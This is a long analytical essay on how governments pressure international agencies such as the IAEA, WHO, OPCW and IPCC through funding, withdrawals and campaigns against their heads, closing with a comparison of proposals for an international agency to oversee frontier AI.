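Governments that keep dangerous technology out of an agency's hands can also pressure the agency, because they pay for it, appoint its head and can leave. Most of the documented cases involve the United States. It has long been the largest funder and has often quarrelled with agencies in public, so the record may understate quieter pressure from other governments.

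### Budgets, staff and heads

Agencies have two main sources of money. Assessed contributions are dues that every member must pay, based mostly on the size of its economy. Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments, foundations and others, which donors often earmark for a particular purpose.

| | IAEA | WHO | OPCW | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €442 million, plus voluntary work | About $2.1 billion, plus emergencies and polio | €83 million | Usually under 10 million Swiss francs |
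| Share from dues | 58% of income in 2024 | Under 20% of income | 96% | None |
| Largest payers | United States and China, 45% of the budget together | China for dues; Germany and the Gates Foundation among the main donors | United States 22%, China 20%, Japan 7% | United States in the past; European governments |
| Staff | About 2,500 | 8,569 at the end of 2025, and falling | About 500 | About a dozen, plus unpaid authors |
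| Who chooses the head | Board, with the General Conference's approval | Assembly, from the board's shortlist | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Member governments, by election |
| Term | Four years, no limit on renewal | Five years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once | Normally one assessment cycle |

The IAEA's regular budget is the same in cash as in 2025, which is a cut after inflation. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives a larger total of €759 million, but nearly €188 million of that is for work that has no donor yet. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) shows that the IAEA received €423 million in dues and €259 million in voluntary contributions that year.

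The OPCW depends least on voluntary contributions. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) divides €80 million among 193 members, 32 of which were behind with their payments when the conference adopted the budget. The members approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026, down from 241. India objected in *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters* that the same budget could have paid for all 241. In the budget decision (OPCW, 2025), the members also said that the Syria mission should be "primarily funded from voluntary contributions", which leaves the agency's most disputed work the most exposed to donors' wishes.

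### Paying late

A government can put pressure on an agency without announcing anything, by paying late. At the end of 2024 the IAEA's members owed it €48.8 million in regular dues, 11.5% of that year's assessment. In May 2026 the EU told the agency's budget committee that the debt had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment (European External Action Service, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*). Grossi warned in June that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

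APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by two former officials, John Carlson and John Tilemann, blames the United States and China and calls their delays in paying "bullying behaviour". Neither government has publicly tied its payments to a finding, so the motive is uncertain. The penalty for late payment is weak, because a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind and can withhold a great deal of money before then.

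### How earmarked money steers WHO

WHO relied entirely on dues when it began in 1948. By 2020–21, dues made up 16% of its approved budget, according to The Sun Malaysia. Hanan Balkhy, who runs WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, said in 2026 that more than 80% of its income was voluntary and that much of this was "earmarked and donor-directed".

Earmarking lets donors influence which work an agency does. If a donor gives WHO $50 million for polio, WHO hires polio staff, often on contracts that last as long as the grant, and cannot move them to another disease when the donor's interest ends. Departments that appeal to donors grow, while those that do routine work, such as collecting health statistics, compete for the small pool of flexible money. Polio eradication accounted for about a fifth of WHO's spending in the late 2010s, probably a larger share than the assembly would have chosen if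 it had controlled the whole budget.

WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that slower collection of dues had left the agency more dependent on "highly earmarked" gifts.

There is much less evidence that donors' money influences WHO's conclusions. China was a minor donor when WHO praised it in January 2020, the obvious case for suspicion. Even in 2022–23 it gave about $156 million, compared with more than $1.2 billion from the United States, according to Polskie Radio. WHO was trying to protect its access to Chinese data, and more American funding would not have secured that access.

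In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. They approved a 20% increase for 2024–25, and WHO (2025) announced another for 2026–27. Together the two increases put dues 44% above their earlier level, if everyone pays. Members will vote on the next increase in May 2027. WHO has also held an "investment round" to find new donors. It had raised $1.7 billion before May 2025, when governments and others pledged at least $210 million more (UN News, 2025).

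### The American withdrawals

Donald Trump first gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave WHO, and Joe Biden cancelled the notice. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the US government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons: WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from "the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". The Trump administration also complained that the United States paid WHO far more than China did.

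The complaint about influence has some basis, because WHO falsely stated that China had shared the virus's genome immediately. But leaving is an odd remedy, because the United States loses its vote on reforms and China becomes the largest payer of dues.

The United States had been paying WHO an average of $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to WDEF's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. It left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reports a debt of $260 million, based on WHO's accounts, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports $278 million.

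WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave, provided it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. WHO argues that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays, which the State Department has refused to do. In May 2026 a committee of the assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The threat of suspension puts little pressure on the US government, which says it is no longer a member.

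WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, reported the position that May:

- 2,507 staff had left by mid-March, and WHO had abolished the posts of 1,232 of them.
- The core budget was still $420 million short, and emergency operations were short by another $553 million.
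- The contingency fund, which pays for the first days of an outbreak response, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million.

Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts* puts WHO's staff at 8,569, down from a peak of 9,457 a year earlier. WHO expected to lose about a quarter of that peak workforce by mid-2026. The United States caused only part of this decline, since other donors were also cutting their funding, as WHO's *Audited financial statements 2025 (A79/14)* acknowledges. These figures measure WHO's capacity rather than people's health, and it is too early to say how many infections or deaths the cuts will cause. The warnings about slower responses to outbreaks are plausible, but many come from officials who are asking for money.

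On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, which he called contrary to American interests. They included the IPCC and the UN climate treaty, but not the IAEA or the OPCW. The IPCC charges no dues, so there was no dispute over unpaid ones. In February 2025 the administration had already kept American delegates away from the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou and ended support for the staff of the panel's working group on mitigation, which an American scientist co-chairs. When the first Trump administration cut its payments to the IPCC in 2017, European governments increased theirs. They could do this because the panel costs only a few million Swiss francs a year. Replacing American money at WHO would be much harder.

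### Three campaigns against agency heads

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Early in 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him, and then asked him to resign. American officials accused him of mismanaging money, demoralizing staff and pursuing ill-judged initiatives. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there and complicated the case for war. He later said that John Bolton, then the State Department's head of arms control, had given him 24 hours to leave and mentioned his children.

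A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special session of the whole conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal needed a two-thirds majority, but abstentions didn't count, so the votes of fewer than half of the 98 delegations were enough. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and some delegations reportedly feared that the organisation might not survive if he stayed.

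Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges found the accusations too vague and held that governments could not end a fixed term at their discretion, because that would expose officials to political pressure. They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

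The OPCW had financial and management problems, which some other governments also complained about. But late payments, including American ones, had contributed to the shortage of money, and nobody independent investigated the charges before the vote. Bustani's plan also might not have affected the war, since UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November anyway and their findings did not prevent it.

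The campaign against Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted American claims about Iraq, went differently. In 2004 the United States opposed a third term for him at the IAEA, citing a principle among large donors that agency heads should serve no more than two. His two predecessors had both served longer, Sigvard Eklund for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16. That December, the Washington Post reported that American officials had been reading transcripts of ElBaradei's intercepted calls with Iranian diplomats to look for material against him, and had found no evidence of misconduct.

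Appointment needs a two-thirds majority on the IAEA Board, so about a dozen of its 35 members could have blocked Mohamed ElBaradei. The United States could not find that many votes against him. No rival candidate came forward by the deadline, and Britain, France and Germany, which were negotiating with Iran, did not want to change the agency's head. The United States dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus.

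Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, lost his post as chair of the IPCC three days before Bustani lost his. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist had sent the White House a memo asking whether Watson could "be replaced now at the request of the U.S." The Bush administration declined to renominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. Many developing countries had their own reason to vote for Pachauri, because he would be the panel's first chair from a developing country.

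### Did pressure change the findings?

Watson's removal did not weaken the IPCC's conclusions. In 2007, under Pachauri, the panel called warming "unequivocal", stronger language than it had used under Watson.

In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, American diplomats reported that Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor at the IAEA, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on important decisions. This kind of influence is more worrying than a public campaign, because a government that helps choose a sympathetic head may never need to threaten one. Yet Amano vouched for Iran's compliance when Trump left the nuclear deal.

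One person cannot easily reverse a finding that rests on many authors, samples and laboratories, but an agency's head has much more freedom to decide when to speak, what tone to take and what to leave out. Pressure is therefore most likely to influence those decisions. It leaves little evidence, because nobody can count the statements that a cautious director-general decided not to make.

### The case for control by governments

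Agency staff are unelected, spend public money and usually have legal immunity. Governments answer to taxpayers and, in democracies, to voters, so it is reasonable for them to set an agency's budget and dismiss a head who performs badly. A secretariat with guaranteed funding could also ignore complaints from the people it is meant to serve.

Funders can put pressure on an agency over conduct that no agency should be free to excuse. In 2021 an independent commission identified 83 alleged perpetrators of sexual abuse during WHO's response to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 21 of whom had worked for WHO. The European Commission suspended funding for several WHO programmes in the country over the allegations.

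WHO also showed that an agency can remove a senior official fairly. In 2022 staff accused Takeshi Kasai, its director for the Western Pacific, of racist and abusive behaviour. WHO put him on leave, investigated, and dismissed him in March 2023 after consulting governments. By contrast, member states voted Bustani out without an investigation. Governments can reasonably judge an agency's conduct or the value of its programmes, but they should not punish it for reporting something inconvenient. Bustani's case is hard to classify because the United States gave reasons of the first kind, but he suspected it was retaliating.

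### What could protect an agency

An endowment would give an agency income that no government could withhold. If the endowment paid out 4% a year, the OPCW would need about €2 billion to replace its whole budget, the IAEA €11 billion to replace its regular budget, and WHO more than $50 billion to fund its core work. A few rich governments or donors could provide the OPCW's €2 billion. An endowment of that size would have removed any fear of losing American dues in 2002, though governments could still have voted Bustani out. The IAEA's uranium bank already works this way on a small scale.

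A larger cash reserve would be cheaper. For the IAEA, a reserve of one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, would cover a month's spending if dues arrived late, but the debt in 2026 was more than three times as large.

Governments could also commit to dues for several years at a time. This would help agencies plan and discourage governments from using each budget as leverage. It would have done little about the American exit from WHO, because the United States refused to pay dues it already owed, and five-sixths of the money it gave WHO was voluntary. WHO would have lost less if dues, spread more evenly among members, had replaced voluntary contributions. The Independent Panel on COVID-19 proposed that dues cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget, but governments agreed to only half.

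The same panel recommended a single seven-year term for WHO's director-general, so that nobody in the post would need votes for re-election. With that rule, Tedros would have had one less reason to avoid offending China in 2020, although he would still have needed its data. Under a similar rule at the IAEA, ElBaradei could not have sought the third term that the United States opposed, but the agency would have lost an experienced head at a difficult time. Watson would have left the IPCC chair after one term anyway. The IPCC adopted such a rule in 2011, with exceptions possible.

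Limiting directors-general to a single term would not have saved Bustani, because governments removed him mid-term. He needed a rule that members could dismiss a director-general only for specified misconduct and after an independent inquiry, and that the tribunal could suspend the dismissal while it heard an appeal. He would also have stayed in office if dismissal had required the votes of two-thirds of all members, rather than two-thirds of those voting yes or no. Both rules would make it harder to remove a bad head, but they would add almost nothing to an agency's budget, and a new agency could write them into its founding treaty.

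## Are failures due to the agencies' design or to powerful states?

Better rules on dues and dismissal would protect an agency only if the rules were the problem. Some scholars blame the powerful states that set the rules, and those states might ignore better rules too. Others blame the agencies' own staff.

### Powerful states or faulty bureaucracies

Realists in international relations argue that because no government stands above states, each state must look after its own security, so an agency can do only what its strongest members find useful. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994), the best-known statement of this view, argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. Much in the record supports this view. Inspectors could search Iraq in 1991 because an American-led army had just defeated it. In 2003 the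 United States invaded Iraq despite the inspectors' findings, which were correct.

Ruggie (1995) replied that American leaders after 1945 wanted more than a favourable balance of power. They backed the UN, NATO and European unification over the objections of realists at the time. Their support is good evidence that they believed institutions mattered, but weaker evidence that institutions did matter.

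Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, complained that scholars had explained why governments create agencies but had paid little attention to what agencies do afterwards. Their account draws on Max Weber's analysis of bureaucracy. Staff have authority because they apply impersonal rules and know more than outsiders, but both the rules and the expertise can cause mistakes. Staff may keep following a procedure that no longer serves its purpose, get used to small departures from safe practice, or listen only to people with the same training.

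WHO's mistake about airborne spread fits this account best, since no government is known to have pressed for it. The IAEA's rule for scheduling visits to Iraq before 1991 and the OPCW's dismissive answer to two dissenting inspectors also fit, because both can be explained without the involvement of a great power.

Principal–agent theory covers both the agencies and the governments that direct them. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of their own, as a homeowner does with a builder. The homeowner cannot watch all day, so the builder is tempted to cut corners, a problem economists call moral hazard. To limit it, the homeowner writes a contract, checks the work and pays in stages. Governments control agencies through mandates, governing bodies, budgets and the choice of a head. Theorists usually predict that an agency with more freedom will perform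 worse, because its staff will pursue larger budgets and more influence. But an agency has nearly 200 member governments as its principals, and some of them may want its work to fail.

### What predicts good performance

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) argues that member governments, rather than the agencies they create, are usually the ones who misbehave. Governments create an agency for a shared purpose, but when circumstances change, individual governments are tempted to use it for their own purposes. Many countries solve a similar problem by giving an independent central bank control of interest rates, so that politicians cannot cut them before an election. National law protects the bank, but nobody can reliably enforce an international agency's independence against its members. For example, the tribunal that ruled for José Bustani after his removal as head of the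 OPCW awarded him money but did not reinstate him.

Lall compared 54 organisations, most of them global. He measured performance with ratings that five donor governments and a network of 18 donor countries issued between 2008 and 2018. The ratings covered results, financial management, strategy and the use of evidence.

He surveyed senior officials at all 54 organisations to measure their independence in practice. He asked whether staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and whether that body voted or waited for unanimity. He also counted income from sources other than governments. He then scored the same features based on the organisations' formal rules.

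The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. In almost half of the organisations, the rules allowed the governing body to decide by majority, but it worked by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto.

Performance ratings were correlated with independence in practice (0.54 on average) but not with independence on paper (−0.04). Lall also controlled for the number of members, their differences in foreign policy and the range of an organisation's work. He estimated that one standard deviation more independence in practice would lift an organisation from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile, compared with the 52nd for the same increase in independence on paper.

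Organisations that perform well might be given more freedom as a result, which would produce the same pattern. Lall modelled both directions and found that freedom affected performance more strongly and consistently than performance affected freedom, though the results of such models depend heavily on their assumptions.

His earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), compares two organisations whose difference in performance realists would struggle to explain. The World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) both had nearly every country as a member, a mandate to promote food security and about 4,000 staff. Yet the WFP was among the best-rated organisations and the FAO among the worst. The balance of power among their members was almost identical, so it cannot account for the difference.

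WHO became less independent in practice than it was on paper. Its Executive Board was supposed to consist of experts, but from the 1950s its members increasingly acted as national representatives. Lall finds that WHO's staff had unusual freedom during the campaign that eradicated smallpox, the organisation's greatest success. Realists could also cite this case, because the staff had this freedom while the United States and the Soviet Union were on better terms. A WHO official told Lall that the organisation was in a "downward spiral", in which interference leads to poor results, which governments then use to justify more interference.

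These findings may not fully apply to inspectors. The 54 organisations include WHO but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the IPCC, and delivering food is very different from accusing a government of cheating. Organisations that monitor compliance tended to be less independent in practice, though this link was no longer statistically significant once Lall accounted for other factors. He found that independence came from partnerships with charities, companies and other agencies, and from tasks that governments find hard to follow, such as field operations. Inspectors can build partnerships with laboratories, but they cannot rely on governments failing to follow their work, because they have to convince governments that their findings are right.

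### When inspection reveals too much

Even a well-run agency may be unable to get the access it needs. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help an enemy.

Their model has two states, one of which might arm in secret. In any period, its effort succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability *d*. A successful weapon reveals itself, so the cheating comes to light with probability *p* + *d*(1 − *p*). Leaving out a discount for future gains, the state will keep the deal if:

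[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most that a deal can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *p* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the right-hand side is 5, and inspectors need at least about a 44% chance of detecting the cheating.

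There is also a maximum safe level of inspection. As inspectors see more, the other state may learn where to aim its missiles or whom to recruit, until it would gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal. If that maximum is 30%, below the minimum, no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one state and safe enough for the other. The two states then arm or fight, although both would have been better off with a deal.

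Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected partly because inspectors would have exposed how few weapons it had, which its navy minister called "the bareness of the cupboard".

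In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

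Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is persuasive about the 1990s but goes too far on the war. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sites connected with his security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not posed this danger, Iraq would have let inspectors see everything and there would have been no war. But in 2002 the Security Council extended the inspectors' access to Saddam's palaces, and the American government dismissed their March 2003 findings.

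An international agency could limit what inspections reveal by telling the other side only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. American spying destroyed that trust in UNSCOM, and Iran has similar reasons not to reveal where its uranium is.

The problem is probably worse where civilian and military equipment look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how such technology affects the chances of agreement.

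### Where each case broke down

The table applies the same four questions to the main cases. A dash means the question did not arise or had little bearing on the outcome.

| Case | Did the agency detect it? | Did it say so? | Was it believed? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programme, before 1991 | No | – | – | – |
| Iraq's lack of a programme, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Not by the United States or Britain | They invaded anyway |
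| North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| North Korea's enrichment, before 2002 | No | – | – | – |
| Iran's enrichment, before August 2002 | No | – | – | – |
| Iran's breaches, 2003–15 | Yes, after tips | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after delays |
| Iran's 60% uranium, since June 2025 | It lost access | It reports the gap | Yes | Not effectively |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | No | Yes, in 2011 | Mostly | No |
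| Syria's chemical weapons, 2014–24 | In part | Yes | Not by Russia | Weakly |
| Russia's Novichok, before 2018 | No | – | – | – |
| Attacks at Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | In part | It does not say who fired | – | – |
| SARS, 2003 | Late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | In part | Too softly | In part | Mostly too late |
| Airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020 | No | It denied it | – | – |
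| Emissions by income group, IPCC 2014 | Yes | Only in the full report | – | – |

In seven of the 15 cases, the agency missed the problem or lost track of it, which is more than one would expect from the usual complaint about weak enforcement. The count is crude because it depends on how one divides the cases and leaves out successes that drew little attention.

The table also cannot show why an agency failed, because agencies can fail at the same step for different reasons. Iraq's safeguards agreement kept inspectors out of most of Tuwaitha, whereas WHO's advisers could have read the same studies on airborne spread as the scientists who disagreed with them.

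### Three comparisons

Comparing different agencies makes it hard to separate one cause of failure from another. For example, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six models for governing AI and could not tell whether the weaker ones suffered from immature design or from a wide gap in ability between the AI and its overseers. Comparing the same agency at two different times removes some of the differences between cases, but never all of them.

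The OPCW worked in Syria under the same convention before and after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. For ten years it could show that Syria's declaration was false but could not find the missing weapons. Within 18 months of his fall, inspectors had found dozens of bombs and rockets. The comparison shows how much detection depends on the inspected government's cooperation. But Russia could no longer keep Assad in power, and Syria's new rulers had good reason to expose him and wanted their OPCW voting rights back. The case therefore offers little guidance on how to win cooperation from a government that would be exposing its own violations.

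The rules and methods of nuclear safeguards changed while the same five countries kept their vetoes on the Security Council. Iraq had passed inspections for years before 1991. After the IAEA began using particle samples and intelligence from governments, it took only months to find that North Korea's first declaration was false. Better methods explain much of this improvement, but the Cold War had also ended, and the United States had become more willing to share satellite photographs. The improvement was limited to places that inspectors knew about and could enter, so others still found Natanz, Fordow and Syria's reactor before the IAEA did. Enforcement by the Security Council did not improve in the same way.

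WHO had more legal authority in 2020 than in 2003, yet it criticised China less. This fits Lall's finding that an agency's written powers are a poor guide to how it acts in practice. But several other things had also changed, including the virus, WHO's leader and China's power.

The 2014 Ebola outbreak is evidence against attributing WHO's failures mainly to China's power. WHO had the same regulations then as in 2020, and the governments concerned were among the weakest in the world, yet it waited until about 1,000 people had died before declaring an emergency. According to Lall, many observers blamed WHO's deference to West African governments that were playing down the outbreak. WHO had also cut its emergency response unit from 94 staff to 34 over the previous five years. It seems to defer to governments whose cooperation it needs, even when they are not great powers.

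### Did powerful states write the rules?

Realists can reply that it makes no sense to weigh design against power, because powerful states chose the design. This is true of the veto, which the great powers made a condition of founding the UN in 1945. Blaming the Security Council's structure for its failure to act on North Korea or Syria therefore also means blaming the states that insisted on that structure.

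The argument that powerful states are to blame is weaker for the rules that require states' consent. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons pressed for the limits on routine IAEA inspections, largely to protect their companies. Several developing countries led the objections to the IPCC's grouping of countries by income. Countries of every size defend their right to keep WHO's investigators out, and weaker states may have more reason to do so, since they are more likely to face intrusive inspections.

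Great powers have also accepted rules that work against them, and lost votes under those rules. No country has a veto in the OPCW. Its members gave it the power to identify who had used chemical weapons, over Russia's objections, and later voted Russia off its Executive Council. The snapback rule in the 2015 nuclear deal restored UN sanctions on Iran against the wishes of Russia and China, though it changed the legal position more than it changed how Russia and China behaved.

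Rules also outlast the balance of power that produced them. Britain and France still have the UN Security Council vetoes they received in 1945, although several countries without one now have larger economies. The distinction between design and power is therefore a matter of degree. It is more practical to ask whether other states can change a rule when the state that benefits from it objects.

### What could be mended without the great powers

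Agency staff could correct some faults themselves. WHO can consult a wider range of scientists and say more plainly when evidence is lacking. The OPCW could publish a full technical reply to its dissenting inspectors. Any agency can regularly list the places it has asked to visit but could not enter, as the IAEA does at Zaporizhzhia.

Other repairs need only one government, or a few. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, even of a great power. Countries that sell uranium or reactors can refuse to supply countries that have not accepted the Additional Protocol. A group of rich countries could endow the OPCW, pay for more laboratories or share more intelligence with inspectors.

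Members could also vote for changes. The OPCW's conference could require an inquiry before a director-general can be dismissed, and the IAEA's Board could ask for a separate team to investigate attacks on nuclear plants. Lall's results suggest that governments may ignore such rules in practice. The rules would be more likely to last if members used them regularly, because a right to vote has little effect once everyone expects consensus.

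Most of these repairs would help agencies detect and report problems. They would do much less to make a great power believe an unwelcome finding, admit inspectors to its own secret sites or let the Security Council punish an ally. Removing the veto would take an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

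## Could an international agency oversee frontier AI?

Nobody has yet written a treaty for an international AI agency, so its founders could leave out some of the rules that have hampered older agencies, such as the Security Council veto. They would still have to decide what inspectors may look at and who acts when a country breaks the rules. The main proposals, which concern frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), differ on both questions.

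### The proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan. Governments would first regulate their own developers. A company planning a very large training run, the long computation that produces a model, would have to notify its regulator, protect the model against theft and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would write common standards for these national rules, check that companies met them and help more countries benefit from AI. Like the IAEA, it would inspect individual projects, including the data centres where companies keep their chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages from cooperation between national testing institutes, with inspections last.

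Belfield proposes supporting the agency with a second agreement, modelled on the NPT. Countries that export the most advanced AI chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any country that the agency had not found compliant. New chips outperform old ones within a few years, so a country could not withstand this restriction for long by stockpiling them.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different body in 2023, the International AI Organisation, which would certify jurisdictions instead of inspecting projects. Belfield compares it to the International Civil Aviation Organization and to the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. Its auditors would check whether a country had adequate rules and enforced them, while the national regulator would visit data centres. Governments should find this easier to accept, but it offers little protection when the government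 itself is cheating, as Iraq's was.

OpenAI made several overlapping proposals in 2026. In May its executive Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (Bloomberg, 2026). In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said an international organization should enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In July Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) added that governments need shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Neither of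 OpenAI's own articles explains who would order a slowdown or how anyone would check that a company had obeyed.

Other developers have a similar interest in such a body. Semafor reported in June that Anthropic also wanted the option to slow or pause research, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought a slower pace would be safer but could not slow down alone. An agency able to confirm that rivals had also slowed down would remove that obstacle.

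The day after his November call for a framework within a year, Guterres told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Xinhua also reported that he wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. He left governments to decide the overseer's powers. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

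| Proposal | Whom it would check | Powers it would need | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | Companies and data centres | Entry to data centres, reports on chip use, access to models for testing | No more imports of advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues' body | National regulators | Audits of a country's rules and enforcement | Loss of certification |
| OpenAI's forum | Leading developers | Authority to set standards and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown | Loss of access to the technology |
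| Guterres's framework | Frontier AI systems | Shared tests and independent oversight | Left to governments |

### The argument over the nuclear model

Some critics think an AI agency would be premature. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that governments act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. By 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but in 2023 nobody had established how AI might cause a comparable disaster. The September statement suggests that more governments have become worried since then. But an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Agreement on the danger may also not be enough,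 since in 1946 both superpowers understood what atomic bombs did and the Baruch Plan still failed.

Afina and Lewis (2023) object to the nuclear model on technical grounds in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. A bomb requires rare materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with thousands of ordinary uses, and anyone can copy it. They would prefer an advisory body like the IPCC, along with national approval of products, modeled on American drug regulation. The two scientific panels on AI now resemble such an advisory body.

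Belfield replies that although a finished model is intangible, making one takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly hold that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Each side has a point about a different stage. Inspectors can watch a physical process until training ends. After that, the model is a file, and Afina and Lewis's objection applies in full.

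Belfield rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Afina and Lewis agree, calling its safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq. But inspectors also missed secret sites in North Korea, Iran and Syria, so the record is weaker than either account suggests. Belfield points out that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, but wide membership shows only that governments accept the agency, which doesn't mean it catches cheats. The IAEA has had its best results measuring material that governments declared. An AI agency with similar strengths would be good at counting declared chips but worse at finding hidden ones.

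Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) is more concerned with enforcement. From the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia, he concludes that verification gives governments valuable information but that great powers decide whether to act on it. He expects compliance with any agreement to rise and fall. He adds that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to safely build the systems it covers, which he guesses might take 10, 30 or 50 years. That standard is more forgiving than the one people usually apply to the IAEA, but the record falls short of even ten years. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, and Iran kept to the limits in its nuclear deal for about three and a half.

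Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an AI agency but thinks it would not prevent a crisis. He says it would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had comparable access and a reputation for neutrality in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet he wrote that "bombs are still falling". Governments disputed the facts that were hardest to inspect, especially whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem. He thinks AI inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but might never learn that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research.

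### What there would be to inspect

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, without addressing whether to copy the whole agency. Krawec assesses how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could work, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

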